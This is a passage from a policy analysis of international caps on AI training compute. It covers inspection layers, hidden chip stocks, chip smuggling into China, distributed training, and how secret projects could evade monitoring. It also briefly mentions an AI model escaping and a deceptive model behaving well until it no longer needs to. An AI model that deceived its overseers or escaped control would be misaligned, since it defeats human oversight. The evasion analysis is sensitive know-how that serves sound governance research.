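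This record is weak evidence about whether developers would move to escape a strict cap, because none of these laws prohibited the companies' main business. The European law also applies to anyone who sells in Europe, so moving the office alone would not have exempted them.

A more general reason for optimism is that countries that ignore international rules have rarely become centres of innovation. Most new technology comes from a few places with skilled workers, investors and reliable courts, and when regulation makes work unviable in one of them, that work often stops instead of moving. After building reactors became uneconomic in the United States, no other country developed a radically new form of nuclear power, and most new reactors are still based on designs from the 1960s or earlier. India and Pakistan stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons but didn't become the leaders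 in nuclear research.

But those two countries managed to copy a weapon that others had already invented, and a low cap would leave developers with plenty to copy. Companies passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and have published a good deal about how to train models of that size. A developer that moved to a non-party to exceed 10^24 FLOP would need another Silicon Valley only if it wanted to advance well beyond today's best models. The argument therefore supports a high cap better than a low one.

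### Staff and bans on assistance

Few people can improve the most advanced models, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a handful moving abroad could make a project outside the agreement much more capable than expected from its chips. The team proposes that parties make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip or otherwise enable banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved to escape the cap would risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting countries outside the agreement. Funded jobs in safer research would also make researchers more expensive to hire away.

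Barring citizens from helping projects abroad has worked on a small scale. In October 2022 the United States forbade Americans to support advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and ASML quickly told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. But the rule did not stop others from going. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Those recruits needed years and a great deal of state money, whereas someone who knows how to train a 10^25 FLOP model could be useful to a new employer within weeks.

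A ban on teaching and publishing would be hard to pass in countries that protect free speech, and engineers who thought the cap absurd would resent the ban more than a limit on chips. Juries would probably be more willing to convict if the government enforced the ban only against people who went abroad to build very large models.

### How one non-party could weaken the rest

The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a single careless project outside the agreement could undo it, and also lists slower kinds of damage. The parties have to pay to monitor every non-party, which is a heavy burden while the coalition is small. A party's own government could secretly move research to an unmonitored country. Progress in chips or training methods outside the agreement would let a dangerous project use a smaller cluster. Companies abroad could undercut companies that bear the cost of complying,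 and the companies abroad would then lobby their own governments to stay out. If one state rushed to build superintelligence and the parties doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the cap and race too.

The draft mainly guards against this by keeping chips out of non-party countries and supervising the parties' own clusters, so that nobody abroad can rent them for forbidden work. If sanctions failed, the parties could attack a non-party project that came close to superintelligence, just as they could attack a state that had withdrawn. But they would find it hard to justify an attack over a model no larger than those already on sale, so a developer abroad that kept its training runs just above a 10^24 ceiling might face little more than sanctions.

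To encourage other countries to join, the parties would also offer technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and would pay part of the monitoring costs for poorer countries. A lower cap makes access to the clusters less attractive, because a country that joined could use them to run existing models but not to train a competitive one of its own. CSIS saw a similar problem in the Diffusion Rule. It argued that telling countries they are unlikely to win is very different from telling them they may not try, and it expected some of the restricted countries to build AI industries that depended less on the United States. If several countries did so under a compute cap, developers wanting to relocate would have more places to choose from each year.

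## Could forbidden training be hidden?

Instead of moving abroad, a developer could break the cap in secret at home. Its chance of success depends mostly on how many chips it has to hide. A month-long run of 10^24 FLOP needs about a thousand chips, which inspectors could easily miss. A company would struggle to hide a run of 10^27 FLOP, but a large state might manage it. A state that could do that could break any of the proposed caps.

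### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how rival states could check on each other. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers describe their declared training truthfully, that known data centres aren't also doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

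Inspectors would start by counting chips. If they know how many chips the factories made and who bought them, they can compare that number with what they find on site. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own survey of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The comparison revealed a gap of 50,000 processors, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, but did not show where they had gone.

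Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to check how people use the chips. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; some older chips may need replacing |
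| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much computing took place | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
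| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If a party refused to cooperate with these checks, the others could presume that it was cheating, as they can under nuclear agreements.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore depend heavily on people disclosing violations.

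A low cap also requires more precise measurements. A declared data centre with 50,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed can perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 2% of that, while a run of 10^26 would occupy the whole building for two months. Inspectors with power meters would almost certainly notice the larger run. To detect the smaller one, they would need to know how efficiently the declared work used the chips. If they assumed 40% and the true figure was 42%, their estimate of the month's computing would be off by more than twice the size of the forbidden run. Baker and colleagues list estimating this efficiency as an open research problem. Records kept by the chips themselves could eventually make the estimates much more accurate.

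The search for undeclared data centres relies more on intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as useful supplements. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could become confident in their checks if the research succeeds. But they deliberately limit this conclusion to large-scale computing, which means thousands of AI chips running for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months perform about 10^25 FLOP. The conclusion therefore applies to a cap at or above roughly that level, and is little help in judging whether inspectors could enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

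### How far a hidden stock of chips would go

The table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach each of four levels of training compute, at 40% of their top speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power needed | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
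| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 700 MW | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |
| 1,500,000 | 2,100 MW | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is rated about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use for training, so the true times could be about half as long, but the overall pattern would be the same.

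A higher cap is much harder for a small evader to break. A company with a thousand hidden chips could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month, but would need eight years to break one of 10^26. Few companies would wait that long, and the chips would be badly out of date by then.

Longer runs also give inspectors more time, as Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inspectors, informants and spies together have a 5% chance each month of exposing the thousand chips. The chance that they expose them before the run ends is

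1 − 0.95^(number of months).

The chance that inspectors would find the chips before the run finished is 5% for a run of 10^24 FLOP, about 40% for one of 10^25 and over 99% for one of 10^26. With the same inspectors and fine, the expected penalty would be about eight times higher at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^24. Inspectors could still find the chips after the run finished, but by then the developer would have a model it could copy.

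The level of the cap makes little difference to a state with half a million hidden chips, which could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in an afternoon and one of 10^27 in two months. Its problem would be hiding the chips' power use of about 700 megawatts, roughly what a small nuclear reactor supplies. Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide, because satellites and grid records reveal their size and power use. But a government has more control over its own grid records than a company does, and it could spread the chips across many smaller buildings. Its rivals would have to look for the chips rather than the training run, because two months is not much time to notice a run.

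### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips can escape a government that is trying to track them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of China's.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. One estimate starts with the chips that leave lawful supply chains. For this, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or reached the wrong buyers. About 90% of these come from two cases, Megaspeed and one in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of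 chips. Most of the allegations remain unproven.

Epoch AI then adjusted the total down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and officials had probably detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are roughly that high. Its median estimate was 530,000.

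This assumption affects the total more than any other. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 if the allegations represented 80% of all smuggling, and 2.8 million if they represented only 10%. Epoch AI's main text gives a plausible detection rate of 10 to 80%, although a footnote gives 10 to 60%.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each sold in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and, for most of the period, about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. It then added an allowance for companies that had arranged their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips because its cases are better documented.

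Other researchers' estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The three estimates aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Trade records alone would have revealed very little of this. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. But investigators who catch a regular smuggler can often uncover years of earlier deals. That helps them work out how many chips are missing,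 though usually too late to stop the shipments.

A compute cap would probably be harder to evade than these export controls, as long as China joined. American officials have been trying to keep chips out of China, whose government doesn't want them to succeed. Under the cap, the Chinese government would have promised to register every chip on its territory, and Chinese sellers would lose their legal market.

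But the smuggled chips are already in China, and American officials don't know where most of them are. They belong to many buyers, so no one could start using them all tomorrow. A secret project that obtained a tenth of them would have 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours and 10^27 in 14 months. At the start of an agreement, the United States would have to find these chips or take China's word for how many it had.

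### What a secret state project could keep

The best-known estimate of how much compute a government could hide comes from the supplement on covert projects in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States, and that both governments are competent. The result, as quoted in a reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A co-author of the plan puts the median at roughly 0.5% and thinks an American project could probably hide a similar amount, though the team has studied that less closely.

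*Introducing Plan A* gives a larger figure for the share of chips that escape the search, 1.5%. The two figures are compatible if 0.5% is the most likely result and 1.5%, which is close to the top of the 80% interval, is a cautious allowance for a bad one.

The figures also don't all have the same denominator. The interval is a share of the world's compute, but Alexander writes at one point that the United States could be sure of tracking 98.5% of China's chips. China has about 10% of the world's compute, so the untracked 1.5% of its chips would be 0.15% of the world's compute, near the bottom of the interval. Conversely, 0.5% of the world's compute would be about 5% of China's. The share of world compute is the safer figure to use because it comes from the supplement itself.

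The same comment also gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of a world stock of 300 million. That stock is far larger than today's 20 million or so because Plan A's deal begins near the end of the decade, by which time the AI Futures Project expects the number of chips to have grown more than tenfold. For today's stock, the same 0.5% would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, with an 80% interval of 20,000 to 280,000.

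A state with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need about ten months to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one with 1.5 million would need 19 days. If the hidden share stays about the same as the industry grows, waiting a few years to sign an agreement makes it much easier for states to cheat, whatever the level of the cap.

These estimates cover what China could hide at the start, before the United States has had years to look for it. They don't cover whether China would try. The co-author estimates an around 20% chance over ten years that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the parties to respond. That is lower than the roughly 50% chance of a breakdown. The project describes its estimates of covert activity as very uncertain.

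Plan A can tolerate some cheating because the lawful projects keep growing. Alexander reports that a secret project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The parties intend to have made their own AI safe by then. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, lawful developers would not grow in the same way. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model at the legal limit every seven hours.

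### Training across many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Researchers have been finding ways to train across several sites with less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites combine their results from time to time. This matters for policy because, as Clark (2025) explained in *Import AI 398*, many proposals assume that governments can control AI by watching large data centres.

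The largest published run that relied on such infrequent communication produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. According to Rahman, training it took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's proposed ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% the scale of a frontier model. If that refers to the same run, it implies that frontier models now use around 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

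Nobody has publicly trained a model across many sites with enough compute to break even the lowest cap. However, the largest such run would need only about twice as much compute to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about two thousand times as much to reach 10^27. Rahman concludes from simulations that training across many sites weakens any rule that depends on the size of a single cluster. The simulation results are less certain at larger scales, because most of the experiments behind them used much smaller models and no more than 16 copies of the model.

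Rahman works at MIRI, whose limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is such a rule. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes amending it so that a cluster would also have to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across many sites and require five times as many sites.

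More sites mean more people who know. At frontier scale, MIRI expects an evader to need tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, and thinks that somebody would almost certainly report it. The arithmetic supports this if the people involved act independently. If each has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^(number of people).

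If each person who knows about a hidden training run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with 10 people, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. If the chance per person were 0.1%, the chance of a report from a group of 100 would be about 10%. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer people, and they would have less reason to be alarmed. Colleagues also influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest.

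A registry of chips would be more dependable than a rule about clusters, because it would cover chips wherever they are. Owners would have to report every purchase, transfer and disposal. Training across many sites wastes some computing power, so it needs more chips than training at one site, and a good registry would leave fewer chips available for hidden training. Astral Codex Ten compares such rules to American controls on medicines like Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections but most other people notice little.

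Chips could also help to enforce the registry. In one proposal that Rahman discusses, trusted servers at known locations send each chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second. If the question and reply take that long to go there and back, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers could narrow down the area. If many chips stopped answering at once, the authorities would know something was wrong. In another proposal, chips stop working unless the authority regularly renews their licences.

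Both proposals work best when manufacturers build the features into most chips from the start, so they would do less about the millions already in use. MIRI relies on finding and registering a very large share of those existing chips as soon as the agreement starts. It would also let the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion, since evidence at one site might lead to others. Rahman adds ordinary police work and forensic accounting, because someone has to pay for the chips. Rahman thinks limiting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic would probably fail against a determined developer.

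Ordinary phones and laptops are a smaller worry. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret. The estimate is less reassuring under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a forbidden training run could then be hundreds of times smaller than a frontier run.

### Illegal CFC-11 production and Soviet germ weapons

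The Montreal Protocol offers an encouraging example of detection. Its parties agreed to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Reported production fell almost to zero, and the amount in the atmosphere declined as expected for some years, but then the decline slowed. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, since 2012, and that someone was probably making the gas again.

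Investigators soon found foam companies in China that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories, punished some producers and tightened its controls. Global emissions in 2019 were back to about their 2008–2012 average.

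Detection worked because the gas spread around the world, beyond the violators' control, and scientists could measure it without anyone's permission. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable. The chips use electricity and give off heat, but a small site used for training looks much like one used for any other computing.

The CFC-11 violation also took more than five years to expose. In that time, a thousand hidden H100s could complete about 60 training runs of 10^24 FLOP or six of 10^25. Five years of extra CFC-11 somewhat delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but the parties could still stop the violation, whereas a model above the danger level might do its damage before anyone noticed a violation. The culprits seem to have been private firms saving money, so the Chinese government had good reason to help once outsiders had exposed them.

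The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can keep a large project secret for many years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A simple estimate based on the number of potential whistleblowers would have predicted exposure within months, but most of the staff had no safe way to report anything, and many knew only their own part of the work. The convention also had no inspectors, so a compute cap with a chip registry and on-site inspections should do better. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that a large workforce alone would expose a secret state project.

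## Is evaded training more dangerous than open training?

A hidden training run is probably more dangerous than an open one, because outsiders can't test the model and the people involved can't warn anyone else about what goes wrong. But a project that has to hide has far fewer chips and staff, so it trains less and more slowly. The total risk depends on both effects.

### Nora Belrose's argument

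In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in an essay that a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more likely. Part of the argument concerned evasion, and it ran roughly as follows:

1. A pause would push work on powerful AI into illegal laboratories and into countries with looser rules.
2. The people doing that work would care less about safety than the developers who had stopped.
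3. So the pause would raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Belrose expected illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to use computing power abroad, and the least cautious researchers to take remote jobs with foreign companies. Belrose also expected governments outside the pause to invest heavily to get ahead while they could. Under American chip controls, Chinese companies have similarly trained models in Southeast Asia and bought smuggled chips at home.

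The usual objection is that this assumes only some countries would pause. Belrose made that assumption openly, and expected AI elsewhere to keep improving, though somewhat more slowly. If the United States, China and the countries that make chips all joined, an illegal laboratory would have few places left to rent computing power, and the first premise would be much weaker. Belrose thought such an agreement very unlikely, because each country would gain by refusing to sign or by cheating. Belrose also opposed it in principle, fearing that an authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. That worry is serious, but it doesn't bear on whether evaded training is dangerous.

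Even a pause by one country might slow the others. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that Chinese AI progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. This probably works better for a short pause than a long one, because once the followers had caught up, they would have nothing left to copy and would have to decide whether to go further by themselves.

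The second premise is plausible, though Belrose gave no evidence for it. Developers who take the danger seriously are the most likely to obey a cap, so those who evade it should be less careful on average. But how much less careful they are depends on how high the cap is. If many competent people think a cap of 10^24 FLOP is absurd, some evaders will be ordinary engineers who believe, perhaps rightly, that a run of 10^25 is harmless. Anyone who secretly exceeds a cap of 10^27 is more likely to be reckless. A low cap may therefore lead more developers to evade it, though they would be less worrying on average.

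Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they leave out how much training the evaders could do. Roughly,

risk from evaded training = amount of training × risk per unit of training,

where a unit might be 10^25 FLOP. If secrecy made each unit ten times as dangerous but cut the amount to a hundredth, the risk would fall by 90%. Belrose's argument needs the increase in danger to be larger than the cut in the amount.

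### Why a secret run would be riskier

A developer working in the open can let outsiders look for problems. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes outside auditors, independent risk assessors and rival companies testing one another's systems. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for openness in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". A secret project has only its own staff to find mistakes, and many of those staff may know only their own part of the work.

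Managers of secret projects would also be in a hurry. If inspectors had a 5% chance of exposing a project each month, three extra months of safety testing would carry a 14% chance of exposure. The managers might reasonably decide to skip the tests, even if they cared about safety.

A shortage of chips makes some precautions harder to take. Researchers can monitor many current models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. A different design might reason more efficiently in a form that people can't read. *Five counterintuitive insights* suggests that countries in a verified slowdown could agree to ban such designs and use more compute to make up for the lost efficiency. A project with a small hidden stock of chips could not easily add compute, so it would be tempted to use the more efficient design.

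Secrecy can also make a model less dangerous in one respect. A company that hides a model can't sell it to the public, so criminals can't rent it to write malware or plan an attack. The extra danger of secret training comes mainly from the company losing control of the model, or from its owner deliberately using it against others.

Nobody has measured how much secrecy adds to the risk of training an AI model. In at least one case in biological weapons research, secrecy contributed to deaths.

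### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, someone at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines kept running for several hours and blew anthrax spores over the surrounding area. Official Soviet figures give 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true figure is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*).

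Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. The strip followed the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, and livestock had died farther along the same line. They concluded that spores that escaped from the laboratory caused the outbreak.

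Staff at Compound 19 had complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. After the leak, senior officers knew what had happened but did not tell the city authorities. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless doctors give the right antibiotics promptly. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that local health officials might have saved more people if they had known what they were treating. Officials also falsified medical records and sent fabricated death reports to the victims' families.

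Foreign governments learned of the accident late. American intelligence agencies re-examined satellite images and signal intercepts only after press reports appeared, according to the National Security Archive. They found possible signs of a serious accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth thirteen years after the leak.

The case shows that secrecy can make an accident deadlier and stop others from learning from it, but it is much weaker evidence that a ban makes work more dangerous. The Soviet Union set up its anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk after the Second World War, before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Armies usually keep weapons laboratories secret anyway, so the filter might well have gone missing without any treaty. The convention probably affected the accident mainly by giving officials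 a stronger reason to lie about it.

The Soviet germ weapons programme grew in secret, so Sverdlovsk also doesn't support the idea that hiding keeps a project small. But AI training, unlike germ weapons, requires scarce chips that only a few factories in the world can make.

An AI accident could have very different consequences. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak ended within about two months. An AI system that escaped and copied itself might be much harder to contain. However, a project that noticed a problem before its model escaped could switch the computers off, whereas nobody could recall the spores.

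### Accidents in open laboratories

Legal, civilian work can go badly wrong too. In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a licensed American manufacturer, supplied polio vaccine that contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues report that the vaccine left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. As at Sverdlovsk, there had been warnings. Swedish researchers had shown that the method for inactivating the virus was unreliable. But doctors could see which patients had received the vaccine, and the authorities withdrew it within about two weeks of its first use. Even so, another company's report of 37 similar cases stayed confidential.

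The records don't show whether secret laboratories have more accidents than open ones. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, 29 of them fatal. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents, including some deliberate attacks, but most were accidents in ordinary research. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that such accidents are the most common kind of incident, but doubt that they are the most worrying. A government running an illegal programme would hide its accidents, and some may never become public. To compare the two fairly, we would also need to know how many laboratories of each kind there were and how much work they did.

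AI companies have accidents in open training too. OpenAI disclosed its models' escape and hacking in July 2026, which let other developers check their own systems for the same weakness. In the interview, Rodriguez asked why developers couldn't keep learning from such incidents. Kokotajlo replied that the most dangerous failures may stay hidden, because a capable, deceptive model could behave well until it no longer needed to. If so, openness helps less with the worst failures than with ordinary ones, and the safety gap between open and secret training is smaller than it looks.

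### How fast could a secret project move?

Having fewer chips doesn't reduce the risk smoothly. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month but would need eight years for one of 10^28. If 10^26 FLOP were enough to be dangerous, the project's small share of the world's chips would offer little protection. If the danger level were 10^28, the chips might fail before the run finished. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thought that most AI chips fail after about five years of use.

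Plan A treats an intelligence explosion as a greater concern than a single training run, because a country that reached one well before its rivals might gain a decisive advantage over them.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to get there, mainly because AI research itself uses a lot of compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains that a project with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and fewer automated researchers. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

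A rough calculation shows how this leads to more than a decade. In one version of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. Suppose that without a deal the leading company would have used 20 million of them for research, 40 times as many as the secret project. Forty is about 10^1.6, so if every tenfold cut has the same effect, the secret project would be slower by a factor of

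6^1.6 ≈ 18.

An intelligence explosion that took the leading company one year would take the secret project about 18 years, or 7 to 28 years using the ends of the project's interval. These estimates assume that both start from the same point and that the secret project's stock of chips stays the same.

According to the AI Futures Project, most of the uncertainty about the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI could keep improving its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Forethought regards a shortage of compute as the best objection to this idea. If that objection fails, a small secret project could move much faster than the calculation suggests.

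A single discovery could also make the estimate useless. Some critics of Plan A expect researchers to find a training method so efficient that it could produce superhuman systems on modest hardware. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare. Gradual improvement would eventually make the estimate useless too. *How slower does takeoff go* puts current gains in software efficiency at perhaps tenfold a year, well above the threefold trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At a tenfold rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in two years. Alexander thinks that once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other could no longer make a deal work.

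### Leaked algorithms and stolen models

A secret project can use some of the lawful developers' progress instead of discovering everything itself. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates how much it could use under three policies, assuming that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from training compute.

| Policy for lawful developers | Algorithms and data that leak | Trained models that leak | Total progress that leaks |
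|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all training code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Let selected auditors see them and report on safety | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Keep them secret, with minimal communication | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

For the first policy, the calculation is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. The original labels the algorithm figures as the share defended, but the totals match only if those figures are the share that leaks.

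Openness therefore makes lawful training safer but also speeds up secret training. Plan A accepts this because it would have lawful developers improve mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can guard, and would hold back new algorithms, which anyone can copy. A cap on training compute instead encourages lawful developers to look for better algorithms. If they publish them, a secret project could use them in a larger training run than the law allows. The MIRI draft bans such research partly for this reason.

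Stealing a finished model saves even more time. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and RAND notes that producing them takes large investments in data, algorithms and compute. A project that would need many months to train a model could copy a stolen one as fast as its connection allowed. It would still need chips to run the model, so theft would not give it as many automated researchers as a large company has.

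Companies have not kept secrets very well. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed their models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The most damaging theft would be of a model that could do AI research by itself. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate that research by the end of 2028, so such a model could exist before any agreement does. The AI Futures Project lists as open questions whether anyone can tell early on that theft is preventable, and how much a secret project could gain by training on another model's answers.

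The effect of ten or twenty years of slow, secret work depends on what everyone else does in that time. One of Plan A's authors, discussing the plan with readers, thought that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little while lawful AI kept improving, but might gain a lot under a complete halt. By 2040, under a halt, the project might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiators elsewhere were still arguing about how to restart. The reader who had proposed the halt replied that spies would more likely than not have found the project by then, and that other countries would very likely bomb it. Even a very capable AI would probably also need factories and robots to defeat other countries, and those would be hard to hide in a world that had stopped building them. The author did not think the outcome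 was obvious.

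## When is an evaded low cap less safe than a respected higher one?

A low cap prevents some legal training that a higher cap would allow, but it may also provoke secret training that the higher cap would not. It is less safe if the extra secret training adds more risk than the prevented legal training would have. In the example below, the low cap stays safer until its evasion rate is nearly three times the higher cap's. It is much less safe if its strictness makes the whole agreement collapse.

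### A worked comparison

Legal training can cause a catastrophe if the danger level lies below the cap. Evaded training can cause one if the danger level lies within the evader's reach. When these chances are small, adding them gives a good approximation:

total risk ≈ (chance that the danger level is below the cap × harm rate of open training) + (chance of serious evasion × chance that the danger level is within the evader's reach × harm rate of evaded training).

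A harm rate is the chance of a catastrophe once somebody trains a model above the danger level. It can be well under 100%, because such a model might not cause one. The rate of serious evasion is the chance that at least one project secretly trains far above the cap while the agreement lasts, not the share of developers who cheat.

This example compares a low cap of 10^24 FLOP with a higher one of 10^25.5 (about 3 × 10^25). All the numbers that follow are invented. The danger level has a 1% chance of being below 10^24, an 8% chance of being below 10^25.5 and a 15% chance of being below 10^26. A serious evader can reach 10^26. The harm rate is 20% for open training and 50% for training that evades the cap, since secret projects have fewer outside checks and more reason to hurry.

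If the higher cap has a 10% chance of serious evasion, its total risk is

0.08 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.0235, or 2.35%.

If the low cap has an evasion rate of e, its total risk is

0.01 × 0.20 + e × 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.002 + 0.075e.

The two caps are equally risky when the evasion rate, e, is about 29%. At an evasion rate of 20%, the low cap's risk is 1.7%, so it is safer even though people evade it twice as often. At 40%, its risk is 3.2%, so it is less safe than the higher cap. Adding the risks from legal and secret training slightly double-counts the cases in which both would cause a catastrophe, but correcting for this only lowers the break-even rate from 29% to 28%.

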